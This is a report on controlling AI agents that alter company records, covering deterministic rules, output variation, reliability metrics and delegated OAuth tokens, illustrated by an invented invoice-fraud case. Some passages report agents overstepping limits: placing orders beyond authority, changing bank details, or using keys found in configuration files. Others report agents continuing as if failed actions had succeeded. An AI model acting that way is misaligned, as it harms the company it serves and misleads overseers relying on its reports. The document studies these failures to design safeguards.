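# Governing AI agents that act across a company's systems of record: controls, audit trails and responsibility

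## What changes when an AI agent can alter business records

A system of record holds the version of a fact that a company treats as authoritative. The company uses its finance system to determine what it owes a supplier, even if a spreadsheet shows a different amount. It relies in the same way on its personnel system for salaries, its customer system for sales, and its ticketing system for work requests. People and other software act on these entries without checking them again. For example, a payment run sends money to the bank account listed in the supplier's record.

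Companies now let AI agents read and change business records. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out through tools. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) distinguishes agents, which act on other systems, from language models on their own, which mainly generate content. According to *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a one-author technical report on evaluating company agents, the practical difference is that a reader can ignore or correct a chatbot's text, while an agent's action may already have moved money or created an obligation by the time anyone looks at it.

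Access rules, audit methods and lines of responsibility were developed for people and for software that behaves the same way each time, so they are a poor fit for an AI agent that can alter business records. An agent works at the speed of software, but its choices can vary from one run to the next, and a single task can take it through several systems managed by different departments.

### How a tool call becomes a changed record

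A language model only produces output such as text. It reaches a business system through a tool call, which is a structured request from the agent to another system, for example to read or change a record. To correct a supplier's postal address, the model writes the name of a tool, such as "update supplier", with the supplier's number, the field and the new value. Ordinary software around the model checks the form of the request and sends it to the supplier system with a credential, the digital equivalent of a staff pass. The supplier system checks that the credential permits the change, overwrites the old address and logs the change. The new address is then the company's official one, even if the change was unjustified.

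Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent designs, writes this cycle as a loop. At step *t* the agent takes in an observation $o_t$ (the text of an email, say) and retrieves whatever stored context $m_t$ bears on it. Then, in simplified notation:

$$p_t \sim L(o_t, m_t), \qquad a_t = C(p_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = T(S_t, a_t)$$

The language model $L$ proposes an action $p_t$, a set of checks $C$ lets through an approved action $a_t$, and the tools $T$ carry it out. $S_t$ and $S_{t+1}$ are the states of the company's systems before and after the step. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws its proposal from a range of possible ones, so the same email can lead to different tool calls on different days. The last term matters most for a business because once a tool call has changed a record, the next step starts from the changed record, and an early error becomes part of the evidence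 for later steps. An agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it has taken so far in one task.

Tool calls also differ in how much harm they can do. Xu separates read-only queries, which carry little risk, from writes and payments, which need more checking because a company may be unable to reverse them.

### How widely companies use such agents

For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026 on behalf of the consulting firm McKinsey. At organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents reported scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Scaling was less common within any single function. Even in IT, the leading function, only 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents.

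KPMG, which sells audit, tax and advisory services, reports a higher figure. In its survey of US executives for the third quarter of 2026, 62% of organisations were "building, testing, or deploying" agents, a category that includes both prototypes and agents in daily use. The previous round surveyed 204 leaders, all at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, according to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026).

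AI use at large companies is a poor guide to its use at other businesses. Only 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI of any kind between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which is based on a nationally representative survey. None of these figures counts the agents that can change a system of record, so the number of such agents remains unknown.

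### How companies controlled changes before

Before AI agents, each system of record had its own controls, and people moved work between them. Employees logged in under their own names, and each account had a role that granted permissions such as "enter invoices" or "approve payments". A fixed workflow sent every invoice along the same route, and the system logged who had done what and when.

Segregation of duties, the rule that no single party may both start and approve a sensitive transaction, tied these pieces together. If the clerk who enters an invoice cannot release the payment, fraud requires two people, and someone else has a chance to catch an honest mistake.

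Automation fitted into this scheme easily enough as long as it did the same thing each time. COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) contrasts generative AI with earlier software robots, which are rule-based programs that carry out predefined tasks. An auditor who follows one such robot through one invoice learns a good deal about how it will treat the next. A generative model may treat the next one differently, so the same walk-through shows only how it handled that invoice on that occasion.

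A finance system still enforces its rules against an AI agent's tool calls and still writes its log. The weak point is the expectation that rules enforced separately in each system will together control a transaction that runs through all of them. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) reduces the older arrangement to three assumptions: humans performed actions, systems enforced rules and auditors reviewed logs. Its claim that agents break all three at once is too strong. Acciarri and Sullivan write for PwC, which sells consulting on this problem.

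### Deterministic and non-deterministic controls

A deterministic control is a rule in code that always gives the same decision for the same input. A finance system might refuse any payment that exceeds the purchase order by more than 2%. It would then always refuse to pay a €1,030 invoice against a €1,000 order, however convincingly the supplier explained the difference by email.

A non-deterministic control is a safeguard whose decision can vary for the same input. One example is an instruction in the agent's prompt to change bank details only when the request looks genuine. The instruction may work on nearly every email, but nobody can guarantee that it will work on any particular one.

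The distinction applies separately to the agent and to the controls around it. A company can put a fixed rule around a variable agent, or set a variable check over a fixed script:

| | Deterministic control | Non-deterministic control |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed script** | The finance system rejects the script's payment if it exceeds the order by more than 2% | A model scans the script's postings for odd patterns |
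| **AI agent** | The finance system rejects the agent's payment if it exceeds the order by more than 2% | A second model judges whether the agent's payment looks reasonable |

Fixed rules are therefore still useful when an agent's behavior varies, but they don't make the agent predictable. Given the same invoice, the agent might propose €1,000 on Monday, which the rule allows, and €1,030 on Tuesday, which it blocks. The rule guarantees only that the limit is enforced, and if the limit is wrong, the same error applies every time.

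A single control can combine a deterministic rule with model output that varies, and this is easy to miss. COSO gives the example of an agent that automatically posts reconciliations to the accounts when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception arises. The comparison with the threshold is deterministic, but if a model produces the confidence score, the score may differ between runs. The same item may then be posted automatically one day and held for human review the next, so anyone assessing such a control has to ask where its input comes from.

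Díaz and colleagues argue that neither fixed rules nor a model's own judgement is enough alone, and recommend layers of both. Fixed rules lack context, and rules strict enough to be safe can stop an agent from doing useful work. A model's judgement is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in a document, email or record misleads the model into treating it as an instruction. Google's admission that model judgement cannot offer firm guarantees is somewhat more credible because the company has its own agent products to promote.

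### An invoice agent at an invented company

In this invented example, a manufacturer called Northmere receives 1,000 supplier invoices a day by email. An AI agent handles each invoice in six steps, using authority Northmere has delegated to it from accounts payable, the team that processes supplier bills.

| Step | System | What the agent does there | Who answers for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
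| 1. Read the email | Invoice mailbox | Reads | Accounts payable manager |
| 2. Find the contract | Contract archive | Reads | Head of legal |
| 3. Match the purchase order | Finance system | Records the match | Financial controller |
| 4. Update the supplier record | Supplier system | Changes contact details, bank details and date of last invoice | Procurement manager |
| 5. Propose payment | Finance system | Creates a payment proposal | Financial controller |
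| 6. Close the ticket | Ticketing system | Changes the status | Service desk manager |

The treasurer releases the day's payments each afternoon from a list of suppliers and amounts. Internal audit reviews each system once a year.

Four of the six steps change a record, for a total of 4,000 changes a day. If the agent mishandled one invoice in a thousand, Northmere would have a wrong transaction every working day, or around 250 a year.

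In one case, an email arrives with an invoice for €18,400 in the name of a long-standing supplier and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The sender is an impostor who has obtained a genuine order number. The agent has permission to read the mailbox, so it reads the email, and it finds a contract in force with the supplier. The order number and amount agree with the purchase order, so the finance system accepts the match. The supplier system lets the agent enter the new account number, because suppliers do change banks and Northmere gave the agent permission to handle such changes. The finance system then checks that the proposed payment goes to the account in the supplier's record, and the check passes because the agent has just entered that account there. The treasurer sees a familiar name and a plausible amount, and the ticket closes.

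Every system permitted its own step, but Northmere has paid a thief. The agent accepted a false statement as true, and the fraud needed no hidden instruction. A tired clerk might have made the same mistake, but Northmere's invoice clerks had no permission to edit supplier records. They passed such requests to procurement, where someone rang the supplier on the number already on file. The segregation of duties depended partly on the roles and partly on that handover. The agent now holds both permissions, one in each system, and a reviewer who looks at either system alone sees a single reasonable role.

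The finance system's check has lost its value for the same reason. Comparing the payment with the supplier's record protects Northmere only if whoever proposes the payment cannot also change the record.

### The control gap between platforms

Acciarri and Sullivan describe a similar failure involving several agents rather than one. The case is set at an unnamed global technology company, and they do not say whether it is real. One agent closes sales in Salesforce, the customer system. Others post the revenue in Oracle, buy outside services through SAP and adjust sales staff's commissions in Workday, the personnel system. Each agent stays within its own platform and passes every access review. Nobody notices a problem for nine months, until an internal audit finds 87 deals on which the commission exceeded the profit margin once the cost of the outside services came in.

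The story is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it helps explain how it happens. The company failed to compare the commission in Workday with the cost in SAP. PwC's Acciarri and Sullivan instead treat the case as a conflict of duties that no single system could detect, but four employees, each working in only one system, could have produced the same 87 overpayments if the commission rule ignored outside costs. At Northmere, by contrast, one party holds two powers that should be separate. A company that looks only for conflicting permissions would catch the theft at Northmere but miss the commission overpayments.

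Gaps of this kind existed before AI agents. A person carrying a file between departments could also overlook a missing cost, and PwC offers no evidence on how often such people caught one. But an agent can remove the handovers at which someone might have asked a question, and it can repeat the same error at a volume no clerk could reach. Sure argues more generally that identity, policy, retrieved information and tool calls may each be valid in isolation and still conflict once an agent combines them. Sure does not measure this, but the Northmere invoice fits the argument closely.

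It is also hard to say who is responsible for the gap. When the real supplier asks for its €18,400, the procurement manager can show that an account with the right role changed the bank details. The financial controller can show that the payment matched the order and the supplier's record. The service desk manager has a properly closed ticket. Each is right about their own system, but nobody had the job of monitoring actions that crossed from one system to another. KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026) traces the difficulty to older governance models, which assume either full human control or tightly limited automation, while agents fall between the two.

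COSO calls for each AI tool to have a named owner who is accountable for the outcome and has the authority to make changes. Giving the owner that authority is difficult at Northmere. The accounts payable manager is the obvious choice for agent owner, the named person who answers for an agent's purpose, permissions and results. But the permission the thief used belongs to the supplier system, where the procurement manager decides who may edit bank details. Unless Northmere also gives the agent owner a say over that permission, the accounts payable manager will answer for a loss they had no power to prevent, whoever legally bears the cost.

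## Which steps to leave to the model and which to fix in code

Northmere lost €18,400 partly because it let a language model decide whether to act on a change of bank details. The company could have written that step as ordinary code, such as a rule that sends every new account number to procurement. The same choice arises at each of the agent's six steps. A model can read an invoice in a new layout, which fixed code does badly, but it may treat the same invoice differently the next time.

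### Why the same request can give different results

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z_i$. Software turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the draw favours high scores. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a support agent with four possible next actions in a refund dispute. At temperature 1, the agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of escalating the case, a 14% chance of asking a question and a 2% chance of denying the request. At temperature 0.5, the chance of a lookup rises to 87%, and near zero a lookup is almost certain.

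Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes the random draw, but the answer can still change because the scores can change. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits. A server handles requests from many customers in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change that order. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the last digits determine which one the model picks.

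In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once the lab made the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The change also made the server slower. In a separate test, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

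Newer work has found further causes of varying output and faster remedies. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that reusing stored calculations can alter the output even when a server handles requests one at a time. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request needing identical output more than halved the speed of a whole batch, from 931 to about 415 tokens a second. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the shape of the calculation constant by padding it, and runs 15% to 324% faster than the method the lab used. A company can usually adopt such methods only if it runs its own model rather than renting one. Some suppliers offer a "seed" setting to make random draws repeat, but they don't guarantee identical output.

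According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these numerical effects are negligible when a token's probability is close to 0 or 1, and significant when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. A model copying a clearly printed total is probably near certain of each digit, so the effects are less likely to change its output than when it judges whether an email looks genuine.

Much of an agent's variation comes from outside the model. The table adapts Hydari and Iqbal's classification to the invoice agent:

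| Source of variation | Example at Northmere | Does temperature zero remove it? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | The model changes the bank details on one run and asks procurement on another | Yes | Temperature zero |
| Server arithmetic | A busy server tips a near-tie | No | A server that always adds in the same order |
| Changed context | The contract search returns a different clause | No | Replaying the exact text the model received |
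| Changed tool results | Another invoice has altered the supplier record since the morning | No | Replaying saved tool results |
| Silent model update | The model's supplier replaces the version behind the same name | No | A fixed model version, if the supplier offers one |

Northmere would want to keep some of this, because the agent should act on today's supplier record. Replaying yesterday's record is useful only in a test.

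How much an agent varies between runs depends on whether one compares its decisions, the order of its tool calls or the values it fills in. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs on invented compliance and data tasks. One setup reached the same decision every time on 84% of cases, but called its tools in the same order on only 26%. In other cases, the order stayed the same while the decision changed. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) cites earlier measurements from six models and 19 tasks, in which the average similarity of tool order was 0.87 and the consistency of arguments, the values an agent fills in, was 0.69. On an invoice, one of those values is the account number, so a familiar sequence of steps gives little assurance that the agent handled the invoice correctly.

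### Repeatable and wrong

If Northmere's software reads "1.250" on a German invoice as one euro and twenty-five cents, it will underpay every German supplier who writes amounts that way. But once someone spots the error, it is easy to trace because the same condition causes it every time, and one correction fixes it.

Models can also be consistently wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of 8,000 runs by four models, found that agents which repeated the same actions were more often correct. But this signal failed on hard questions, which the study defined as those the models mostly got wrong. In 52 of the 61 cases where a model behaved consistently on a hard question, an approximate text match scored its answer as wrong. A high error rate is expected on such questions, but consistency gave no warning of it. Running the invoice agent three times and comparing the results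 would catch random slips, but a convincing forged email might fool it all three times.

### How errors add up over six steps

Suppose the agent gets each of its six steps right 99% of the time, and an error at one step has no bearing on the others. The chance that a whole invoice goes through correctly is

$$0.99^6 \approx 0.941$$

so about 59 of the 1,000 invoices a day contain at least one error. To bring that down to one invoice a day, each step would have to be right about 99.983% of the time, or roughly one error in 6,000 steps.

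The weak assumption here is that steps fail independently. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats this as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law. Errors tend to cluster because some invoices are harder than others. Suppose 900 of Northmere's invoices are clean, with each step 99.9% reliable, and 100 are bad scans, with each step 90.9% reliable. The average step is still 99% reliable, but only about 49 invoices contain an error, and about 44 of those are bad scans. Northmere could prevent most of these errors by sending bad scans to a clerk, an option that isn't visible in the simple formula because it treats all invoices alike. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) measured this kind of clustering in a simulated household environment. For both models it tested there, multiplying the average step reliabilities made the agent look less reliable than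 it was.

An early error can also cause later ones. If the agent misreads the supplier's name in step 1, it may open the wrong contract in step 2 and alter the wrong record in step 4, so one faulty invoice leaves several false entries. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of this from other studies. In one, the older model GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its software edits, but with only 57.2% after an edit had failed. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap. Researchers avoided this problem in another experiment by planting errors in a model's earlier output, and its later accuracy fell.

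Correcting errors during a run makes irreversible failure less likely. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error, about 60% do.

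Agents can't be relied on to recover from errors on their own. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Their own study covers 95 failed runs of older multi-agent systems, annotated by a language model. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The study covers only failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents recover, but it suggests putting fixed comparisons in code between the steps, such as checking the invoice total against the purchase order, instead of waiting for the agent to notice a mismatch.

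### Success on every attempt

An average success rate can't distinguish an agent that always handles the same invoices correctly from one that handles every invoice correctly some of the time. The measure pass^k does. It is the share of tasks that an agent completes on all of $k$ repeated attempts, whereas pass@k counts a task if at least one attempt succeeds. If task $x$ succeeds with probability $p_x$ on each independent attempt, then over $N$ tasks

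$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} p_x^{\,k}$$

Two agents can each succeed 60% of the time but differ widely in pass^20, the chance of completing a task on all 20 attempts. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^20 of 60%, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task has a pass^20 of almost zero. The first agent is far easier to deploy, because a company can find out which tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

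Models with similar success rates on a single attempt can differ much more in how consistently they succeed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for system access. They checked the final records, including for changes nobody had asked for. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate on a single attempt, at 66.5%, compared with 57.4% for the open-weight Kimi-K3. But Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 attempts for 47.5% of tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so for only 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, completed about 89% of the tasks at least once but only about 11% every time. Most failures began with a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked.

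The newest results, from November 2026, come from *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which ran agents through 100 simulated days of office work with colleagues, three times each. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68.2% of runs. It completed 84.0% of the tasks at least once but only 50.0% all three times. The benchmark probably understates performance on ordinary work, because it includes only tasks that at least one of four earlier models had failed. Even so, the results show clear progress. On the original τ-bench, an older test of customer service agents, the rate of success on all eight attempts fell below 25% in one domain, according to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026).

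The agents' pattern of failures is more useful to Northmere than their total scores. They passed 92.8% of the checks that were technically difficult, but only 69.7% of those that depended on other people, such as whose approval an action needed. Giving the models more time to reason reduced cases where they failed to act by 30%, but cases where they acted when they shouldn't have by only 10%. These results are a good reason to set limits on an agent's actions in code, even where it reads documents well.

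Repeating one task is also a slightly artificial test, since Northmere's invoices are all different. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gave agents ten different cases of each task type in ServiceNow, a ticketing system. Its preferred agent had a 69.4% chance of getting all ten right for catalogue requests, and a zero chance for every category that involved reading or calculating a displayed value. The models tested are no longer the newest, but arithmetic such as adding up an invoice is easy to do in code anyway.

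### Three designs in order of freedom

The most restrictive design is a fixed workflow in which the model only extracts data. Code decides the order of the steps and carries out every action. The model reads an email and fills in set fields such as supplier number, order number and total. It can put a wrong value in a field, but it can't skip a step, such as the purchase order check, or add a new one.

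A company gives the model more discretion when it lets the model choose among approved procedures. If Northmere receives an invoice with no order number, the model might ask the supplier for one, forward the invoice to the buyer or hold it as a possible duplicate. The model can pick the wrong procedure, but each one is fixed code, so Northmere can work out in advance what it would do.

In the least restricted designs, the model plans its own steps. To investigate a disputed invoice, it might search emails, compare delivery notes and go back to the contract, in an order that depends on what it finds. Code still restricts which tools the model can use and checks each action it proposes.

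Salesforce, which sells business software and an agent platform called Agentforce, has documented a way to mix these designs that it calls hybrid reasoning. Its language Agent Script combines logic instructions, which run the same way every time according to Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics*, with prompts, which go to the model. Salesforce (2026) gives the example of an agent that must verify a customer before it shares order details. A prompt can specify that sequence but can't guarantee it, so the developer writes the verification as logic and leaves the conversation to the model.

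Salesforce came to this through its own difficulties. It acknowledges in *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* that agents in its first deployments did not always behave as intended, even with detailed prompts. In December 2025, Holmes and McLaughlin's *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined* reported a broader loss of confidence. Salesforce called that account an oversimplification, according to Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*. The company's admission about prompts is credible because it was selling agents at the time. Its promise that a script gets the rules right every time deserves more caution, since it also sells the script. Code runs a rule reliably, but someone may have written the wrong rule, or a model may have chosen the wrong branch before the code ran.

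### The case for fixed steps and the case for freer agents

Fixed steps are cheap and predictable, and a company can test them before running them on its records. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared scripted automation with an autonomous agent on the same healthcare reports. They were equally reliable, but the agent cost about 19 cents per report, compared with 3 cents for the script. Fixing the structure need not make the results worse. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* reports that in its experiments, a check that rejected badly formed plans before any tool call made the runs fully reproducible, and task success also improved.

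A company can write some scripts after an agent has found what works. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that handles faults in a cloud network. An agent works out how to deal with a new kind of fault, and engineers' software turns solutions that keep working into fixed procedures. After eight months, fixed procedures handled about 45% of cases, agents 25%, and hybrids of the two 30%. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. Malik works on the system and had no comparison group, but the method could plausibly work for any process with recurring cases.

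Its default thresholds would be too low for payments. A procedure needs 10 successful agent runs to become a hybrid and 50 successful hybrid runs to become fully fixed. It also has to pass tests and, for the last stage, human review. After 50 successes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 0.1%, Northmere would need about 3,000 invoices without an error, or three days' worth.

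The argument for giving agents more freedom is that a script can handle only the exceptions someone foresaw, and suppliers change their layouts, combine two orders on one invoice or deduct an old credit. One of Malik's fixed procedures broke when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The system returned the work to a hybrid that included a model, which handled the new format. The healthcare comparison used a single stable portal and did not fully test such changes, which should favour an agent.

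Models also keep improving, and a script written around the weaknesses of an old one may outlive its purpose. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 32.1% of single attempts and Claude Opus 5 on 66.5%. Small gains per step can matter a great deal on long tasks, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues. With independent steps of reliability $p$ and no self-correction, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability $s$ is

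$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. A newer model can be worse at a company's own work. GPT-6 Astra scored below the older GPT-5.4 on single attempts in the same tests.

The two cases can be reconciled because they mostly concern different parts of a task. A model's flexibility helps with reading the documents a company receives, where exceptions appear. Predictability matters most when software changes a record or moves money. For example, a model can read an unusual invoice while fixed code determines where the payment goes.

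### A rule for dividing the steps

Northmere should fix an action in code if an error would be hard to reverse, or if it would be both serious and hard to notice. It can leave a step to the model if mistakes are easy to undo and likely to be noticed. Where a risky step needs interpretation, the model should supply a value or a suggestion, and code should decide what happens next. Even for harmless steps, a simple rule is better than a model if it works as well, because it costs less.

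| Step | Can Northmere reverse an error? | What is at stake? | Would anyone notice? | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the email | Yes, by reading it again | Little, until a later step uses the data | A wrong total, yes; a wrong supplier, less surely | Model extracts fields; code checks the sums and the supplier number |
| 2. Find the contract | Yes | Little, because the agent only reads | Usually, if supplier and dates disagree | Model searches; code confirms supplier and dates |
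| 3. Match the purchase order | Yes, until payment | The invoice amount | Yes, by comparing figures | Code compares; model suggests an order only if the number is missing |
| 4. Update the supplier record | The record, yes; payments already sent, often not | Every later payment to that supplier | Hardly, because finance relies on this record | Code sends changes of contact or bank details to procurement, and enters the invoice date itself |
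| 5. Propose payment | Only until the treasurer releases it | The invoice amount | Hardly, if name and amount look familiar | Code builds the proposal from the order and the supplier record |
| 6. Close the ticket | Yes, by reopening it | Little | Yes, when the supplier asks | Code closes it once a payment proposal exists |

Step 4 treats a new telephone number as strictly as a new bank account because procurement verifies a change of account by calling the number on file. If an impostor first got the agent to change that number, the verification call would go to the impostor.

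With this division, the model might still treat the forged email about the €18,400 invoice as genuine, but the payment would go to the account already on file, and procurement would receive the request to change the account. Invoices that fail a check would go to a clerk or to a model that chooses among approved procedures. If a fixed step breaks, Northmere should hold the invoice rather than let a model make the payment, even though a network repair system might fall back on a model.

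On an ordinary invoice the model now handles only two steps. If each is 99% reliable and the code for the other steps is correct, about 20 invoices a day would contain an error instead of 59, before the checks catch any of them. Correct code matters a lot here, because a wrong rule in step 5 could affect all 1,000 invoices on the day Northmere introduces it.

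## Giving the agent an identity and limiting its permissions

Under Northmere's new division of work, code sends every change of bank details to procurement. But the supplier system still accepts these changes from the agent's account. Until someone removes that permission, a mistake in the code, or a forged email that leads the model to call the wrong tool, could cause the same theft again.

Northmere therefore has to decide which identity the agent logs in with and what each system allows that identity to do. The usual aim is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the rights its work requires.

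Dividing the steps has made this easier. For ordinary invoices, the model only needs to read the mailbox and the contract archive. The fixed code that matches orders, enters invoice dates, proposes payments and closes tickets can log in under a separate identity. If the supplier system can only grant permission to edit a whole record, however, the code that enters the invoice date could also change the bank account. In that case, Northmere would do better to store the date somewhere else.

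### Four ways to log in

| How the agent logs in | What the receiving system's log shows | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed user session | "Ana Ruiz", a clerk | Nobody can tell the clerk's actions from the agent's, and the agent gets all her rights |
| Shared service account | "finance-service" | Several programs or people could have acted, and the account has the rights that all of them need |
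| Its own identity | "invoice-agent" | The log doesn't show whom the agent was working for, and the agent may use its rights for someone who lacks them |
| Its own identity, acting for a named user | "invoice-agent for Ana Ruiz" | Every system has to support it, and a user with wide rights can delegate too much |

Borrowing a session is the quickest option to set up. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, describes giving agents personal or company credentials as a common pattern. It warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove that a party did something it later denies. If Ana Ruiz denies changing a supplier's account, Northmere's log can't show whether she or the agent did it.

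A service account is a login for software. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical team that hurriedly gives a procurement agent an existing account with broad rights. The agent places orders beyond its authority and changes supplier bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approves those changes automatically. The agent combines the same two powers that cost Northmere €18,400.

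Service accounts often rely on a long-lived key, and anyone who obtains the key can use it. NIST notes that companies often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent searching for a way to finish its task may find one there and gain permissions nobody meant to give it.

Giving the agent its own identity suits Northmere's routine work, because invoices arrive when no clerk is logged in and naming a clerk anyway would make the log false. When a clerk asks the agent for something, the log should name both. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide by engineers from firms including Google, Amazon and Intel, separates an agent's own rights from those it exercises on someone's behalf. Some of these firms sell identity products, but a company can build much of what the guide recommends on its existing login systems.

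### How a delegated token works

OAuth 2.0 is a standard for giving software limited access to a system without sharing a user's password. An authorization server issues the software a token, a digital pass that usually expires after a short time. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how software can trade one token for another.

Suppose Ana Ruiz asks the agent to find out why a supplier disputes an invoice. The exchange could run as follows:

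1. Ana logs in and receives a token that identifies her. A field called `may_act` can name the invoice agent as a party allowed to act for her.
2. The agent obtains a token that identifies the agent itself.
3. The agent sends both to the authorization server, Ana's as the `subject_token` and its own as the `actor_token`. It also names the system it wants to use and the rights it wants there.
4. The server validates both tokens and applies Northmere's policy. It can refuse the request or grant fewer rights.
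5. The server issues a new token for the finance system.
6. The agent presents the new token. The finance system checks the issuer, the intended recipient, the expiry time and the rights before it answers.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.northmere.example",
  "aud": "https://finance.northmere.example",
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "sub": "ana.ruiz",
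  "scope": "invoice.read order.read",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The first `sub` (subject) identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` (actor) identifies the party acting. `iss` is the issuer, `aud` is the intended recipient, `scope` lists the rights, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970.

If the agent sends only Ana's token, the new token identifies Ana alone and the finance system treats the agent as if it were her, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the standard lets the authorization server decide whether to name both parties. A product can therefore support RFC 8693 and still issue tokens that don't name the agent. Northmere should decode a real token to look for the `act` field, and then check that the finance system copies both names into its log, since an older system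 may have room for only one.

Tokens can also be stolen, and anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. NIST points to an extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. The authorization server should also make the agent prove its identity before exchanging any token. RFC 8693 makes this check optional but warns that without it, anyone with one stolen token could trade it for others.

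Canceling the original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. The exchange happens once and creates no close link between the two, so if Northmere cancels Ana's token at noon, the agent's token may keep working until it expires. The example tokens in the standard last a minute or an hour. The Coalition's guide recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for delegated tokens.

### How authority should narrow at each hand-over

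An agent acting for a user should have only the rights that the user, the agent and the task have in common:

$$E = U \cap A \cap T$$

$U$ is the set of things the user may do, $A$ the set the agent may ever do, and $T$ the set the task requires. The overlap $E$ is what the agent may do now. For Ana's request it might look like this:

| Right | Ana Ruiz | Agent | Task | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
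| Read the disputed invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the legal team's notes on the contract | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read staff expense claims | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read other suppliers' invoices | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The finance system should accept a request only if Ana's rights, the agent's rights and the task's rights all allow it. If it accepted a request that either Ana's rights or the agent's rights allowed, it would combine their powers instead of limiting them. Fixed code should set the task's rights, for example according to the type of ticket. If the model chose them, a malicious email could cause it to request more.

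OAuth can undo some of this narrowing, because when a token covers several systems, every right in it applies to all of them. If the agent requests one token with "read" and "write" rights for the contract archive and the ticketing system, it can write to the archive even if it only needs to write to the ticketing system. Using a separate token for each system avoids this.

A right such as "propose payments" is also broad because it doesn't limit the supplier or the amount. NIST and the Coalition recommend an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can describe a specific operation, such as proposing a payment of up to €18,400 against one purchase order. These details restrict the agent only if the finance system can interpret and enforce them.

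The same rule applies when one agent passes work to another. If $E_{k-1}$ is what the previous agent could do, the next should have

$$E_k = E_{k-1} \cap A_k \cap T_k$$

so its rights can shrink or stay the same, but never grow. If the invoice agent asks a translation agent to read a delivery note, the second agent needs access to that note and nothing else in the case. The Coalition's guide adds a limit on the number of hand-overs, and says that withdrawing authority at one point should cancel everything further down the chain.

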